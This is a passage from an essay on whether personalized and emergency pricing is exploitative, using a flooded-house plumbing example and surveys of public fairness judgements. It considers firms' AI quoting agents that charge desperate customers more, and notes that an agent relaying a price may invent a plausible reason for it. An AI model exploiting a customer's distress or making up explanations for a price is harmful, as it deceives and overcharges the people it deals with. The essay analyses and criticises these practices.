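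Sharing the gain also makes the price rise with the customer's desperation. If Chloe's limit rises from $800 to $1,100 when the water reaches her hall, a firm that takes half of the gain will raise its price from $600 to $750, even though the going rate is still $600.

Charging the going rate also seems acceptable when the seller makes a living from other people's troubles. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) don't consider it exploitation when a desert café sells water to thirsty walkers for about what other customers pay, though the walkers would pay far more. Matt Zwolinski thinks a contractor who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down doesn't exploit the owner. Plumbers also profit from burst pipes, and few people mind if the price is normal.

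Wertheimer's ban on pressure may be too broad, though. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone who will pay more for a sandwich because she forgot her lunch. That doesn't seem unfair. We might feel differently if a thief had taken her lunch or if she were starving, which suggests that the cause and degree of the pressure both matter.

Even if Chloe ignored a plumber's warning about the pipe for a year, her carelessness costs the firm nothing at $600, because it still earns its usual profit. If sellers always had to be lenient with people in trouble, people might take more risks and leave sellers to bear the cost, a problem known as *moral hazard*. That is a better objection to making the firm charge her less than the going rate than to holding it to $600.

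The philosophers Ruth Sample, who considers Wertheimer's test conservative, and Jeremy Snyder both argue that a fair exchange must leave people with enough to meet their basic needs. A $600 repair would take more than a quarter of desperate Chloe's money for the month, so on their view even the going rate might be too much. One objection, given in the encyclopedia, is that such a rule is hard to apply to a single sale. Someone who buys an apple surely doesn't have to pay enough for the stallholder to live on. Similarly, it is hard to see why the plumber Chloe happens to call should have to make up for her low income.

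### The case for calling it exploitation

Suppose rival firms would fix Chloe's pipe for $600, but the water is rising and she has no time to compare prices. The firm's agent works this out and quotes her $1,000. She accepts. She would have paid up to $1,100, so her consumer surplus is $100.

In ordinary speech, to exploit people is often to harm them, but most philosophers also use the word for unfair deals that benefit both sides. They compare the victim's position with what it would have been under a fair deal, and not only with what it was before. Valdman (2009), in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation*, argues that we have a duty not to extract excessive benefits from people who can't reasonably refuse our offers. Together with Wertheimer's standard for the price, this gives an argument against the firm:

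1. In a competitive market, informed customers would pay $600 for this repair.
2. At $1,000 the firm therefore takes $400 more from Chloe than a fair price would give it, which is an excessive benefit.
3. Chloe can't reasonably refuse the offer, because her house is flooding and she has no time to look for another plumber.
4. It is wrong to extract excessive benefits from people who can't reasonably refuse.
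5. So it is wrong to charge Chloe $1,000, even though she agrees to it.

A defender of the firm might dispute the third premise because Chloe could call other plumbers. The rabbis faced the same question about the fugitive at the river. According to JUSTICE, Rabbi David ibn Abi Zimra held that the man was in distress even if he could have used another ferry, because he was in a hurry. The ferryman was effectively a monopolist to the fugitive, and the same seems true of the first plumber to answer Chloe's call.

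Valdman's condition may be too narrow, as *Exploitation and the Vulnerability Clause* argues. The paper also argues that answers like Wertheimer's are too broad. The single mother with two jobs in Shiller's example rarely has time to compare prices. She could reasonably refuse any one offer of a new kettle. But if shops charge her more because she has no time to look elsewhere, they take advantage of her much as the firm takes advantage of Chloe, though for smaller sums.

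The firm might also say that it never meant to exploit anyone, because its software learned on its own that callers with water in the hall rarely turn down a high quote. Intention does matter on some accounts. The philosopher Benjamin Ferguson, whose view is discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a seller exploits people when it gains unfairly from them and believes, or should have believed, that the gain wrongs them. A firm that lets software set its prices without checking why some customers pay more is negligent, and Ferguson's account does not excuse negligence.

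Chloe's consent is a better defence. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* argues that in many standard cases of exploitation the weaker party gives valid consent. If valid consent makes a deal permissible, those deals aren't wrong. Chloe understands what she is buying, and no one has threatened her. But she doesn't know that other firms would charge $600, or that the agent raised her price because of the flood. Her consent is less informed than that of the hiker, who knows that water is cheap in town.

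### Better than no repair?

Someone could also accept that the price is unfair but question whether charging it is wrong. The firm doesn't have to answer the phone at night. If it had ignored Chloe's call, she would have had no repair, and few people would have blamed it. By answering, it made her $100 better off, so it seems odd to blame it for helping her only a little.

This reply relies on what philosophers call the *non-worseness claim*, the principle that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than not dealing with them if you had a right not to deal with them, both sides benefit and consent, and nobody else suffers. Zwolinski, one of its best-known defenders, argues in *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008) that people are largely mistaken to condemn sellers who raise prices in an emergency by more than their costs have risen. He denies that laws against the practice are justified,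 that it is immoral, and that it shows bad character.

The claim doesn't obviously protect the firm here, because the firm has rivals. Chloe has no time to compare prices, but if nobody had answered, she would have called another plumber. Suppose that would have taken half an hour, during which the water did another $150 of damage, and the next plumber would have charged $600. That would have cost her $750 instead of $1,000, so she ended up $250 worse off than if the firm hadn't answered. She accepted the quote only because she didn't know how good her alternative was.

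The non-worseness claim is much stronger when no other plumber would have answered, but most writers on exploitation still reject it. One objection is that the firm had a duty to help, so it had no right to ignore the call. This is plausible when somebody is drowning, but less so when a carpet is getting wet.

Someone can also accept the right to do nothing and still object to the price. The philosopher Joe Horton imagines two children trapped in a collapsing building. You can save them only by letting the building crush your arms, so doing nothing is permissible. But once you have decided to go in, you can save both children without further injury to yourself. Saving only one would then be wrong, even though it is better for the children than doing nothing.

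This shows that doing some good can be wrong even when doing none is permissible. But the comparison with plumbing isn't exact, because the firm gives up $400 by charging Chloe $600 instead of $1,000. Whether that is too much to ask depends on whether the firm had any fair claim to the $400, which brings the argument back to the going rate.

Even Zwolinski doesn't accept every price a desperate person would pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a later work in which he says it would be wrong to rescue someone stranded in the desert in exchange for everything they own, even if poor planning had put them there. The disagreement about Chloe is therefore partly about how far above the normal price a seller may go and how serious the emergency has to be.

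Whether the law should forbid such prices is a separate question. *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, a paper on low pay in sweatshops, suggests that we should sometimes allow wrongdoing because more good comes of it. A limit on night-time prices shows how this could happen. If a plumber is already on duty and the repair costs the firm $400, then under a legal limit of $600 he will still come and Chloe will save $400. But if keeping him on duty at night costs the firm another $500 per call, it would lose $300 on each call at that price and stop answering at night.

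A competitive price for a night repair would then be about $900. Wertheimer's test would allow the firm to charge every night caller that much, and Aquinas might agree, since the extra covers the seller's own costs. Neither would justify adding another $200 because customers are desperate.

### Mourners, patients and dying phones

The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) contains seven hypothetical cases in which a company charges more because of something it has learned about the customer. Most involve a customer in need or with few alternatives. The agency's legal concern is with sellers who don't adequately disclose this pricing, but the cases also work as moral tests. The answers in the last column are judgements about an ordinary customer, not the FTC's.

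| What the company sells | What it has learned | Could the customer reasonably refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| A ride to a medical facility | The passenger may be in mortal danger | No |
| Food delivery | The customer probably can't leave home | Only if another service delivers |
| A hotel room | The guest is travelling to a funeral | Only if there are other rooms nearby |
| Home-security cameras | The customer was recently the victim of a crime | Usually, though fear may rush the decision |
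| Milk for delivery | Several children live in the house | Usually |
| A ride | The passenger has no rival apps installed | Yes, after a few minutes' effort |
| Goods on a shop's website | The shopper is already in the shop or its car park | Yes |

Valdman's principle clearly rules out the price of the ride to hospital. It probably also rules out the delivery price for someone who can't go out, at least where only one company delivers. It is harder to apply to the last few cases, because those customers could refuse. The going rate is more useful there, since each company charges its chosen customer more than it charges others for the same thing.

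The funeral case shows why it matters whose need raises the price. If a famous singer dies and thousands of fans want rooms near the church, every room in town becomes more expensive, much as corn did in Dunkirk. A mourner who pays $300 that night pays what everyone else does. If the hotel charges $300 only to the guest whose emails mention her father's funeral, she pays more because of her own need, like Locke's captain.

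The passenger without rival apps may not want the ride any more than anyone else does. The company charges more because this passenger, like Chloe with her flood, is less likely to compare prices. A company can therefore exploit need and a lack of alternatives separately, and a rule that only banned charging more for need would miss this case.

In a similar, well-known allegation, a whistleblower from a major ride-hailing company said its app quoted higher fares to passengers whose phone batteries were nearly flat, since they might have no other way home. New York's city council cited the whistleblower when it passed its ban on surveillance pricing. Smalley, who reported this, does not name the whistleblower or the company, and quotes no reply from the company.

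The suspicion is at least ten years old. In 2016 Keith Chen, then Uber's head of economic research, told the American broadcaster NPR that people whose phones were nearly out of battery were more willing to accept Uber's higher surge fares. He said Uber didn't use this to set prices, and the company still denies doing so. His remark shows that a company can know about such a pattern without acting on it. If the whistleblower's account is true, at least one company did act on it, but outsiders can't check the account from the council's summary.

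If the app does charge passengers more when their batteries are low, the company has little defence. A low battery doesn't make the trip longer or the driver's work harder, so Aquinas would find no loss to charge for. It doesn't make rides scarcer either. It only leaves the passenger a few minutes to find a better offer. The company could answer that even the higher fare is better than a night on the street, but if a rival app would have offered a normal fare, the passenger might have been better off if this app had never loaded.

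### The going rate for a one-off job

So far we have assumed we know the going rate for Chloe's repair. Anchors and bottles of water have familiar prices, but each leak is different, and a firm that quotes privately leaves little evidence of what it charges.

Even when a job as a whole is unique, its parts often aren't. A plumbing firm might charge $150 for materials, $90 for the call-out, and $120 an hour for three hours' work, a total of $600. For the same job at night, it might charge $210 for the call-out and $180 an hour, a total of $900. Customers can compare firms' call-out charges and hourly rates before they need a plumber.

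This way of pricing also separates the two uses of Chloe's remark that there is water in her hall. If pumping it out takes the plumber an extra hour, she pays another $120 at the daytime rate, but the formula ignores her desperation. Someone still has to estimate the hours, though, and an agent could overcharge Chloe by quoting six hours for a three-hour job. An hourly rate does little good unless the firm estimates hours the same way for everyone or charges for the time the plumber actually takes.

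Another way to find the going rate is to ask several firms for quotes. If three plumbers quoted $540, $600 and $690 for the same repair, a reasonable person would put the going rate somewhere in that range. The later scholastics similarly thought of the just price as a range. Chloe can't collect quotes while her house floods, but a researcher or regulator could collect them later using her photographs and the plumber's notes.

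The method works only if the other plumbers base their prices on the job rather than the customer. Suppose every firm in town uses a quoting agent, and each agent can tell that Chloe is desperate. She might get quotes of $980, $1,020 and $1,050, which are close enough to look like evidence of a going rate. Past sales wouldn't help either. If firms had charged customers like Ana $450, customers like Ben $750 and customers like Chloe $1,050, the average would be $750, but this would only reflect how desperate or well off the customers were.

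Wertheimer's test avoids this problem in principle, because it uses the price firms *would* charge in a competitive market with informed customers. But someone still has to estimate that price, and one way is to start from the firm's costs. The repair itself costs the firm $400. If the van, the office, idle hours and a normal return for the owner add $200 to each daytime job, competition should bring the price to about $600. The firm knows these figures, but Chloe doesn't. As personalized quotes spread, estimates of the going rate would depend less on prices anyone could observe and more on the firm's private accounts.

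### Lawyers' and doctors' fees

Lawyers have long sold services that vary from client to client. Their clients are often in trouble and have revealed a good deal about their finances. In 1908 the American Bar Association adopted its *Canons of Professional Ethics*. Under Canon 12, a client's ability to pay couldn't justify charging more than the service was worth, but a client's poverty might require a lower fee or none at all.

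Canon 12 treats the value of the service as a ceiling and allows lower prices. If the plumbing firm followed the same rule and the repair was worth $600, it could charge Ana $450, which would still cover the direct cost of her job. It could charge Ben and both Chloes no more than $600, though it might charge desperate Chloe less. The rule allows discounts for people with little money but not surcharges for people with more. The surcharge bans that business groups favour have a similar aim, but their ceiling is the list price, which the firm chooses, rather than the value of the service.

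Its modern successor, Rule 1.5 of the association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct*, forbids unreasonable fees and lists eight factors to consider, none of which is the client's wealth. They include the time and skill the work requires and the fee lawyers in the area customarily charge for similar work, which is a fairly direct measure of the going rate.

Two other factors come closer to the client's need. One is the amount at stake and the result the lawyer obtains, and the other is any time limit that the client or the circumstances impose. A lawyer can therefore charge more for an urgent case in which a client could lose a house. This may be partly because urgent work pushes other clients aside and a costly mistake could lead to a large claim against the lawyer. But the rule doesn't limit lawyers to recovering such losses, so it allows the seller more than Aquinas did. A plumber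 who relied on it might argue that Chloe's house was at stake too. The local fee would still count against a price of $1,100, but it is only one of eight factors, and the rule includes no formula for weighing them.

Before health insurance became common, many American doctors charged on a *sliding scale*, with high fees for rich patients and low fees, or none, for poor ones. They usually defended this as a kind of charity, with the rich paying for the treatment of the poor. In 1958 the economist Reuben Kessel argued that it looked more like a monopoly charging each customer as much as that customer would pay. As evidence, he pointed to the medical profession's resistance to prepaid health plans that charged people the same whatever their income. Doctors could still treat the poor cheaply under such plans, but the plans threatened the higher fees they collected from the rich.

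Even if Kessel was right about the profession as a whole, some doctors surely used the fees of the rich to treat the poor. But a banker who got a large bill couldn't tell whether his money paid for anyone else's operation. A surgeon who followed Canon 12 could still operate on poor patients for free, but he couldn't charge the banker more than the operation was worth just because the banker could afford it.

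## What people judge to be a fair price

Aquinas, Locke and Wertheimer reasoned about what a seller may charge, and researchers have asked ordinary people the same question. For forty years, most have said that a seller may charge more because its costs have risen, but not because the buyer has no choice but to buy. People are less consistent about discounts and prices that differ between customers.

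### Snow shovels, lettuce and rent

For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler telephoned adults in Toronto and Vancouver, described invented business decisions and asked whether each was fair. In the best-known question, a hardware store raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of the 107 people asked, 82% called this unfair.

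The researchers explain such answers by a principle of *dual entitlement*. Customers are entitled to a *reference price*, the price they regard as normal, and the firm is entitled to its normal profit. (In New York's bill, "reference price" instead means a price the seller offers to the public.) The firm may raise its price to protect its normal profit, but not to gain extra profit at the customer's expense.

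Let *p* be the reference price, *c* the firm's usual cost and *d* its cost today. The highest fair price is *p* + (*d* − *c*) if costs have risen, and *p* if they haven't. The formula doesn't include the customer's need. The table applies the formula to the plumbing firm, with the going rate of $600 as the reference price and $400 as the usual cost.

| What has changed | Highest fair price | Closest survey question | Answers |
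|---|---|---|---|
| Parts cost the firm $50 more | $650 | A grocer passes on a 30-cent rise in the wholesale price of lettuce | 79% acceptable |
| Parts cost the firm $50 less | $600 | A factory saves $20 on each $200 table and keeps its price the same | 53% acceptable |
| A frost bursts pipes all over town | $600 | The store charges more for snow shovels after a storm | 82% unfair |
| The firm has no local rival | $600 | A grocery chain charges 5% more in a town where it has no competition | 76% unfair |
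| Chloe's hall is flooding | $600 | A landlord adds $40 a month on learning that a tenant is unlikely to move | 91% unfair |

The landlord question is the closest to the case of an agent giving a quote. Shortly before renewing the lease, the landlord finds out that the tenant's new job is close to the house, so he raises the rent $40 more than he had planned. A firm that quotes Chloe $1,000 because of the water in her hall does the same thing. This question drew the strongest objections of the five, and Kahneman and his co-authors concluded that people find it exceptionally offensive when a seller exploits one person's special dependence.

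But the rule also allows sellers to pass on higher costs to customers who can't afford them. In another question, a landlord's costs have risen and he raises the rent of a tenant on a fixed income, who will have to move out as a result. Three-quarters of respondents accepted this. So the rule would protect Chloe from being charged extra because the flood has made her desperate, but it wouldn't give her a lower price for having little money.

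The public is also stricter than Locke, who thought the corn merchant could fairly charge the going rate in a hungry town. Most respondents would apparently object if the firm charged everyone $700 after a hard frost, unless the frost had raised its costs.

People object partly to who gets the money. Asked about a store that finds one last popular doll before Christmas and auctions it, 74% of respondents called this unfair. When the proceeds went to UNICEF, only 21% did. Parents with little money have no better chance of getting the doll in the second case, so respondents seem to have minded the store's gain more than the use of price to decide who got it.

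### Which price counts as normal

Unlike a shopper who bought a shovel last week and knows what shovels cost, Chloe may never have paid to have a burst pipe repaired. Kahneman and colleagues think that in a first transaction, people use the prevailing competitive price as their reference. If Chloe doesn't know that price, the firm can try to supply a reference price. For example, if its agent tells her that such jobs usually cost $1,200, a quote of $1,000 may seem generous.

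People who have dealt with a firm before have a stronger reference point for judging its terms. In the survey, 83% of respondents called it unfair for a photocopying shop to cut an employee's pay from $9 an hour to $7 because others would now work for $7. When the employee left and the shop hired a replacement at $7, 73% found it acceptable. By the same reasoning, if the plumbing firm charged Ben $600 last year and now quotes him $750 for the same job, he has a complaint that a new customer quoted $750 may not have.

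Sellers have an incentive to do the opposite, because they know more about their regular customers. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2019) report in *Does everyone have a price?* that in 2000 a regular Amazon customer saw the price of a DVD fall after he deleted the cookies that identified him. After the press covered the story, Amazon said it had only been testing random discounts, and it refunded people who had paid more than the average.

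Whether people judge a price rise unfair can also depend on the price they compare it with. In one question, a dealer who has been selling a scarce car at its list price starts charging $200 more, and 71% call this unfair. In a version put to different people, the dealer has been selling the car for $200 below list and goes back to the list price. Only 42% call that unfair, although the price rises by the same amount. People seem to see a surcharge as a loss and a withdrawn discount as a missed gain.

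A plumbing firm that wants to charge Chloe $1,000 would therefore do better to advertise $1,000 and give most callers $400 off. Invented list prices like this make surcharge bans hard to write, and the survey suggests that they would also mislead many customers into thinking the pricing is fair.

### The Dutch surveys

Questions about landlords and shovels give only indirect evidence of what people think of prices based on customer data. Joseph Turow and colleagues ran early American surveys on the subject in 2005 and 2009. Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius believe their survey was the first detailed one in a European country.

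An April 2016 survey asked a representative sample of 1,233 Dutch adults about web shops using data about visitors to adjust prices, so that two people may see different prices for the same product at the same time. The description was worded to avoid the term "discrimination". More than 80% thought the practice at least somewhat unfair, and 65% gave it the lowest rating on a seven-point scale. More than 72% leaned towards a ban. Most were judging the idea in the abstract, since 57% said they had never experienced it.

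Calling the price difference a discount made it only slightly more acceptable. About 65% still found it unacceptable to base a discount on a person's online behaviour, such as the websites they had visited. Who would benefit made almost no difference, as 40% gave the lowest mark to a discount for themselves and 42% to a discount for others.

Dual entitlement doesn't explain this well, because a discount leaves nobody paying more than the reference price. Perhaps people objected to the tracking mentioned in the question rather than to the lower price. They may also have suspected that a shop that could pick out some customers for discounts would charge the rest more.

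In November 2016 the researchers asked 1,202 people about fifteen specific practices. For each, they took the percentage who gave it one of the two highest marks and subtracted the percentage who gave it one of the two lowest. The table shows the results for nine of the practices.

| Practice | Net approval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A supermarket gives loyalty-card holders a discount | +32 |
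| Students get a discount | +27 |
| A market vendor charges less to people who look poor | −22 |
| Holiday cottages cost more during school holidays | −25 |
| Umbrellas cost more when it rains and are almost sold out | −44 |
| Umbrellas cost more when it rains and are not sold out | −47 |
| A supermarket charges more where its rent is very high, less where it is low | −48 |
| An airline raises fares when seats are almost sold out | −56 |
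| A hotel site charges Apple users more than others | −75 |

The umbrella study found the same result as the snow-shovel study, in another country and thirty years later. Whether the shop was running out of umbrellas hardly affected how fair people thought the higher price was, although an economist would say that a higher price helps to ration umbrellas when they are scarce and otherwise mainly transfers money to the shop.

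People don't always accept higher costs as a reason for a higher price, as in the case of the supermarket with the high rent. In the Canadian surveys, though, 62% accepted a higher rent in a building with more expensive foundations. The difference may be that Dutch shoppers expect a carton of milk to cost the same in every branch of a supermarket and consider the rent the supermarket's problem. If so, a plumbing firm that charges Ben more because he lives far out of town might have to explain the extra charge carefully.

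The market vendor does roughly what Coker and Izaret recommend, charging less to people who seem to have less money, yet more people strongly objected to this than strongly approved. Student discounts, which also tend to help people with little money, were popular. A student can prove eligibility with a card, but the vendor judges people by their appearance, which is closer to what a quoting agent does when it guesses at Ana's budget.

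### American opinion in 2025 and 2026

Most Americans favor equal prices when a pollster asks in general terms. In Ipsos' *People are not fans of dynamic pricing*, a poll from around the time of the Instacart dispute, 78% said every buyer should pay the same price, and six in ten said the price should be the same no matter when someone buys.

Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026) gives similar figures from a May poll. In that poll, 80% of voters agreed that every customer should pay the same price for the same item, and nearly 80% thought it unfair for companies to set prices using personal data. Groundwork campaigns for a ban, and people tend to agree with statements like "everyone should pay the same". But 72% also said they would accept smaller discounts on average if everyone were offered the same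 price.

Responses were much more divided when the question was more neutral. In December 2025, Talker Research asked 2,000 Americans to compare the fairness of personalized and fixed pricing. Personalized pricing was less fair according to 37%, more fair according to 30%, and no different according to 33%. Yet 66% said they would stop using a retailer that had charged them more than someone else because of their data. Evidently, some people who didn't consider personalized pricing less fair would still object if it made them pay more.

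The most detailed answers come from Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2026). The research organisation NORC interviewed a representative sample of 2,183 adults in April and asked which reasons for giving ride-hailing passengers different discounts were acceptable. People could choose several reasons. They knew such apps well enough to have an opinion, though 36% had never used one.

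- 52% accepted discounts based on habits, such as how often someone uses the service.
- 45% accepted discounts for members of other loyalty schemes, such as an airline's.
- 27% accepted different discounts for locals and visitors.
- 16% accepted discounts based on the destination, such as an expensive hotel or a motel.
- 9% accepted discounts based on other personal data, such as gender, household income or type of phone.
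- 18% said companies shouldn't give different customers different discounts for any reason.

Another 5% gave no answer, so about 77% accepted at least one reason for different discounts. If the Groundwork and Consumer Reports samples reflect the same public, at least 57% of people both want everyone to pay the same price and accept some discounts that only certain customers get. They may think of "the price" as the figure on the label, separate from any discount, or they may support equal prices as a general rule with exceptions, as people do with many moral rules.

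The 9% figure doesn't show how many people would accept a discount based on low income alone, because the question combined income with gender and the customer's phone.

Some respondents may also misunderstand what the pollsters are asking. The American Economic Liberties Project (2026), which supports bans on surveillance pricing, held focus groups in April to find out how to argue for such bans. Many participants at first confused personalized pricing with inflation and talked about the cost of groceries and housing. Once they understood the difference, most distinguished sharply between prices based on who you are and prices based on market conditions.

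Most respondents to the Consumer Reports survey wanted limits on how much ride-hailing prices could rise with demand. 41% wanted the law or some other rule to keep prices the same whatever the demand, 32% would allow increases up to a fixed limit, and only 6% would allow increases without one.

### When software names the price

A price may also feel more or less fair because an AI agent quoted it rather than a person. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) compared customers' reactions to the same offers from an AI and from a human. Customers were more likely to buy and more satisfied when a worse-than-expected offer came from an AI, but they responded better to a human when the offer was better than expected.

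The researchers explain both results by the motives that customers see behind an offer. Chloe may think a plumber is greedy if he quotes her $1,000 in person, and Ana may think he is kind if he quotes her $450. Customers see weaker intentions, good or bad, in a machine, so they blame it less for the high price and give it less credit for the low one.

Similar behaviour appears in games where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything, so rejecting a poor offer costs money but punishes the person who made it. In an experiment by Kahneman and his co-authors, most people were willing to give up $2 rather than accept an unfair division of $10. Researchers at University College Dublin gave people a choice between taking $0.10 and rejecting it, with real payouts. According to TechRound, people accepted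 a poor offer more often from an AI than from a human.

People may also treat an AI less kindly. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew an AI was making the other side's decisions. When they weren't sure, they behaved normally. This fits the other results if people feel that, with a machine, there is nobody to punish and nobody to be considerate towards. Chloe might accept a high quote more readily from an agent than from a plumber, while Ben might feel freer to bluff an agent.

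General distrust of machines probably won't stop customers from buying. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) combined 943 results from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms in marketing. Customers were often sceptical of these machines but bought from them about as readily as from people. The studies cover many tasks besides quoting prices, so we can't use them to confirm that customers accept bad offers more readily from a machine.

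An agent that chats and sympathizes may lose some of this protection, because customers see stronger intentions in a humanlike machine. A firm could exploit this by giving Ana her $450 quote in a warm voice with a name, and Chloe her $1,000 quote in a flat, mechanical style. Chloe would overpay by $400 whichever style the agent used. Garvey and colleagues advise marketers to make AI agents seem more or less human depending on the situation. They also ask whether it is right to use AI to get past customers' resistance to poor offers, and hope that publicity will make customers more alert.

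### What customers do about it

People can call a price unfair in a survey without having to act on that judgment. Kahneman and colleagues tried to get closer to behaviour by asking what people would do if their drugstore raised its prices while its only competitor was temporarily closed, and 68% said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away. But respondents were still predicting their own behaviour, as were those who told Talker Research they would leave.

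In a field experiment published in 2010, Eric Anderson and Duncan Simester measured the actual purchases of customers who had recently paid a higher price for an item that the firm later discounted. According to Xie's summary, those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months. They also bought less in other product categories, and the effect was greatest among the firm's most valuable customers.

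When a firm cuts its price for some customers, those who agreed to the original price can feel that they have lost money, even though the firm took nothing more from them. If Ben pays the going rate of $600 for a repair and learns that his neighbour Ana got the same repair for $150 less, the firm may lose some of his future business.

Whether the overcharge is profitable also depends on how strongly customers react. Suppose a satisfied Chloe would have hired the firm ten more times, earning it $200 each time. If she hires it 14.8% less often after finding out about the overcharge, the firm loses $296 in future profit, which is less than the $400 it gained by charging her $1,000 instead of $600. If two-thirds of customers in her position leave for good, as the Talker Research poll suggests they might, the average loss is about $1,300. The firm would then lose money by overcharging, at least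 if customers usually found out. The field experiment involved a milder provocation than a surcharge on a flooded house, so the 14.8% figure may be too low for Chloe.

Other shoppers may follow the lowest price. *Loyalty Has a Price Tag* (University at Buffalo, 2025), a survey of 2,011 American shoppers, found that 52% disliked dynamic pricing, but most would switch retailers for a 20% discount. A quoting agent that offers such discounts to a rival's customers could gain business even from people who disapprove of the method.

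### Can a majority make a price unfair?

In their paper, Kahneman and colleagues use "it is fair" to mean that a substantial majority of the people surveyed think so. They didn't try to settle what is really fair, but there are two ways to argue that majority opinion bears on that question.

One is that a shared norm can create obligations. Pushing to the front of a queue is unfair partly because everyone else is queueing. The argument for repairs might run like this:

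1. Most people accept a norm that a seller shouldn't charge a customer more because that customer is in trouble.
2. Sellers benefit from the norm, because customers who trust it will call without first protecting themselves against being overcharged.
3. It is unfair to benefit from other people's trust in a reasonable norm while secretly breaking it.
4. So it is unfair to charge Chloe more because her house is flooding.

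The third premise needs the word "reasonable". In a town where most people expected shopkeepers to serve white customers first, a shopkeeper who served people in order of arrival would break a shared norm but do nothing wrong. So we need a reason to think a norm is good, and a survey showing that most people share it doesn't give us one.

The second premise is also doubtful for repairs. Kahneman and his co-authors asked how many mechanics out of ten would save an absent customer money by repairing a part instead of replacing it. The average answer was fewer than four. People who expect so little don't much trust the trade, although their low expectations don't excuse the mechanics.

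The other argument treats survey respondents' judgments as evidence of what is fair. Suppose 157 people, the number who judged the landlord, each have a 55% chance of being right about a moral question and make up their minds independently. The majority will then be right about 90% of the time. But if a shared misunderstanding lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be wrong about 90% of the time, and a larger survey would make a wrong majority even more likely. So the strength of this argument depends on whether something misleads most respondents in the same direction.

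People may be unaware of the benefits of personal prices. Gizmodo's *Majority of Americans Support Ban on Surveillance Pricing and Electronic Shelf Labels* reports a poll for a food workers' union in which 68% worried that surveillance pricing would raise costs and only 5% thought it would lower prices. Yet in Dubé and Misra's model of ZipRecruiter, 63% of customers would pay less under personal prices. Zhang (2026) told a US Senate committee that passengers may dislike the fares they face, but average domestic fares have fallen by nearly 40% in real terms over three decades. That is limited evidence for personal prices, because airlines have mostly used dynamic pricing, and competition and lower operating costs could also have brought fares down.

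In the Dutch survey, approval of the fifteen practices rose only slightly with education. Each step up in education added 2.6 points to a total score that could range from 15 to 105. If education is a rough guide to understanding, lack of understanding explains only part of the hostility.

Familiarity could also mislead people about what is fair. Kahneman and colleagues stress that a reference price matters because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just, and that terms that seem unfair at first can become normal in time. Experiments in *What Makes a Price Fair?* (Herz and Taubinsky, 2018) also found that people's experience in a market becomes a reference point for what they think is fair. If every plumber in town charged flooded callers $1,000 for ten years, people surveyed might call the price acceptable. Chloe would still seem to have a complaint, since she would lose the same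 $400 for the same reason. Familiarity doesn't always make people accept a practice, though. The Dutch still hated higher fares on nearly full flights after airlines had charged them for decades.

A third worry is that people approve of rules that favour themselves, and any random sample contains far more customers than shop owners. But selfish customers wouldn't let a grocer pass on the whole rise in the price of lettuce, and the Dutch respondents judged a discount for others almost exactly as they judged their own. Richer respondents were slightly more tolerant of the fifteen practices, though they could expect to pay the higher prices more often. The greater danger is that most customers might approve of a rule because they gain from it at the expense of a few. If the 63% of ZipRecruiter's customers who stood to save money had voted for personal prices, the firms facing quotes of several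 thousand dollars would have had just as much reason to object.

Customers' satisfaction with their own deals is even weaker evidence of fairness than their opinion of a general practice. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a pilot experiment in which AI agents traded people's belongings for them, people whose agents used a weaker model got worse deals but didn't notice. Chloe may likewise thank the firm for a $1,000 repair because she never learns about the $600 one.

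These doubts affect some opinions more than others. Respondents who condemned the landlord knew why he had raised the rent, and nothing suggested that his extra $40 a month would make anyone else's home cheaper. Aquinas, and Locke in his discussion of the anchor seller, also reached similar verdicts by argument. The respondents' verdict is therefore fairly good evidence against charging Chloe $1,000. The belief that everyone should pay the same price is much weaker evidence against charging Ana $450, since many people who hold it also accept loyalty and student discounts. To learn what they think of Ana's price, a pollster would have to tell them that she would go without the repair at $600.

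## Telling the customer that the price is personal

Two-thirds of people in the Talker Research poll said they would leave a retailer that charged them more because of their data, but customers can do that only if they find out. Some people conclude that secrecy is what makes a personalized price unfair. On this view, if Chloe knows that the firm used what it learned about her to set her price, and she can still refuse, $1,000 is a fair price to ask.

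This view has practical advantages. Nobody has to work out the going rate or a fair share of the gain, Ana keeps her discount, and customers who don't mind personal prices can keep paying them. But customers must both know that the price is personal and be able to refuse it, and lawmakers have mostly worked on disclosure.

### Lying, answering and volunteering

Honesty about a price could mean not lying about it, answering truthfully when the customer asks, or telling the customer without waiting to be asked.

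If the agent tells Chloe that $1,000 is the firm's standard price when most customers pay $600, it is lying to her, which hardly anyone defends. But a true statement can mislead her just as badly. For example, "Repairs like yours usually come to about $1,000" would be true if the firm had overcharged everyone who called about a flood that year.

A duty to answer goes further. Suppose Ben asks whether other customers pay the same. The agent could say no, or it could decline to discuss how the firm sets prices. Ben can learn something from a refusal too, because a firm with one price for everyone would readily say so. But the duty helps only if Ben thinks to ask and the agent knows the answer. If a separate program sets the price and the agent only relays it, the agent may not know why the price is high, and a language model in that position can easily make up a plausible reason, such as the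 price of copper. To answer honestly, the agent needs either the real reasons or an instruction to admit that it doesn't have them.

People have argued since antiquity about whether sellers have a duty to volunteer information. In *On Duties*, Cicero imagines a merchant who brings corn to Rhodes during a famine and knows that more ships are on the way. The Stoic philosopher Diogenes of Babylon would let him keep quiet as long as he tells no lies, but another Stoic, Antipater of Tarsus, thinks he must tell the buyers. Cicero agrees with Antipater, because the merchant keeps quiet for his own profit about something the buyers would want to know. Aquinas considers almost the same case and concludes that the merchant doesn't have to tell them.

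Chloe has a stronger claim to the truth than the people of Rhodes. They know that more ships might come, whereas she may not know that the flood affected her price. The merchant's secret is also news about the market, and letting merchants profit from such news encourages them to bring corn quickly to hungry towns. Letting a plumber profit from knowing that Chloe is desperate brings few such benefits if he would have come for $600 anyway.

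### Deception and unfairness under Section 5

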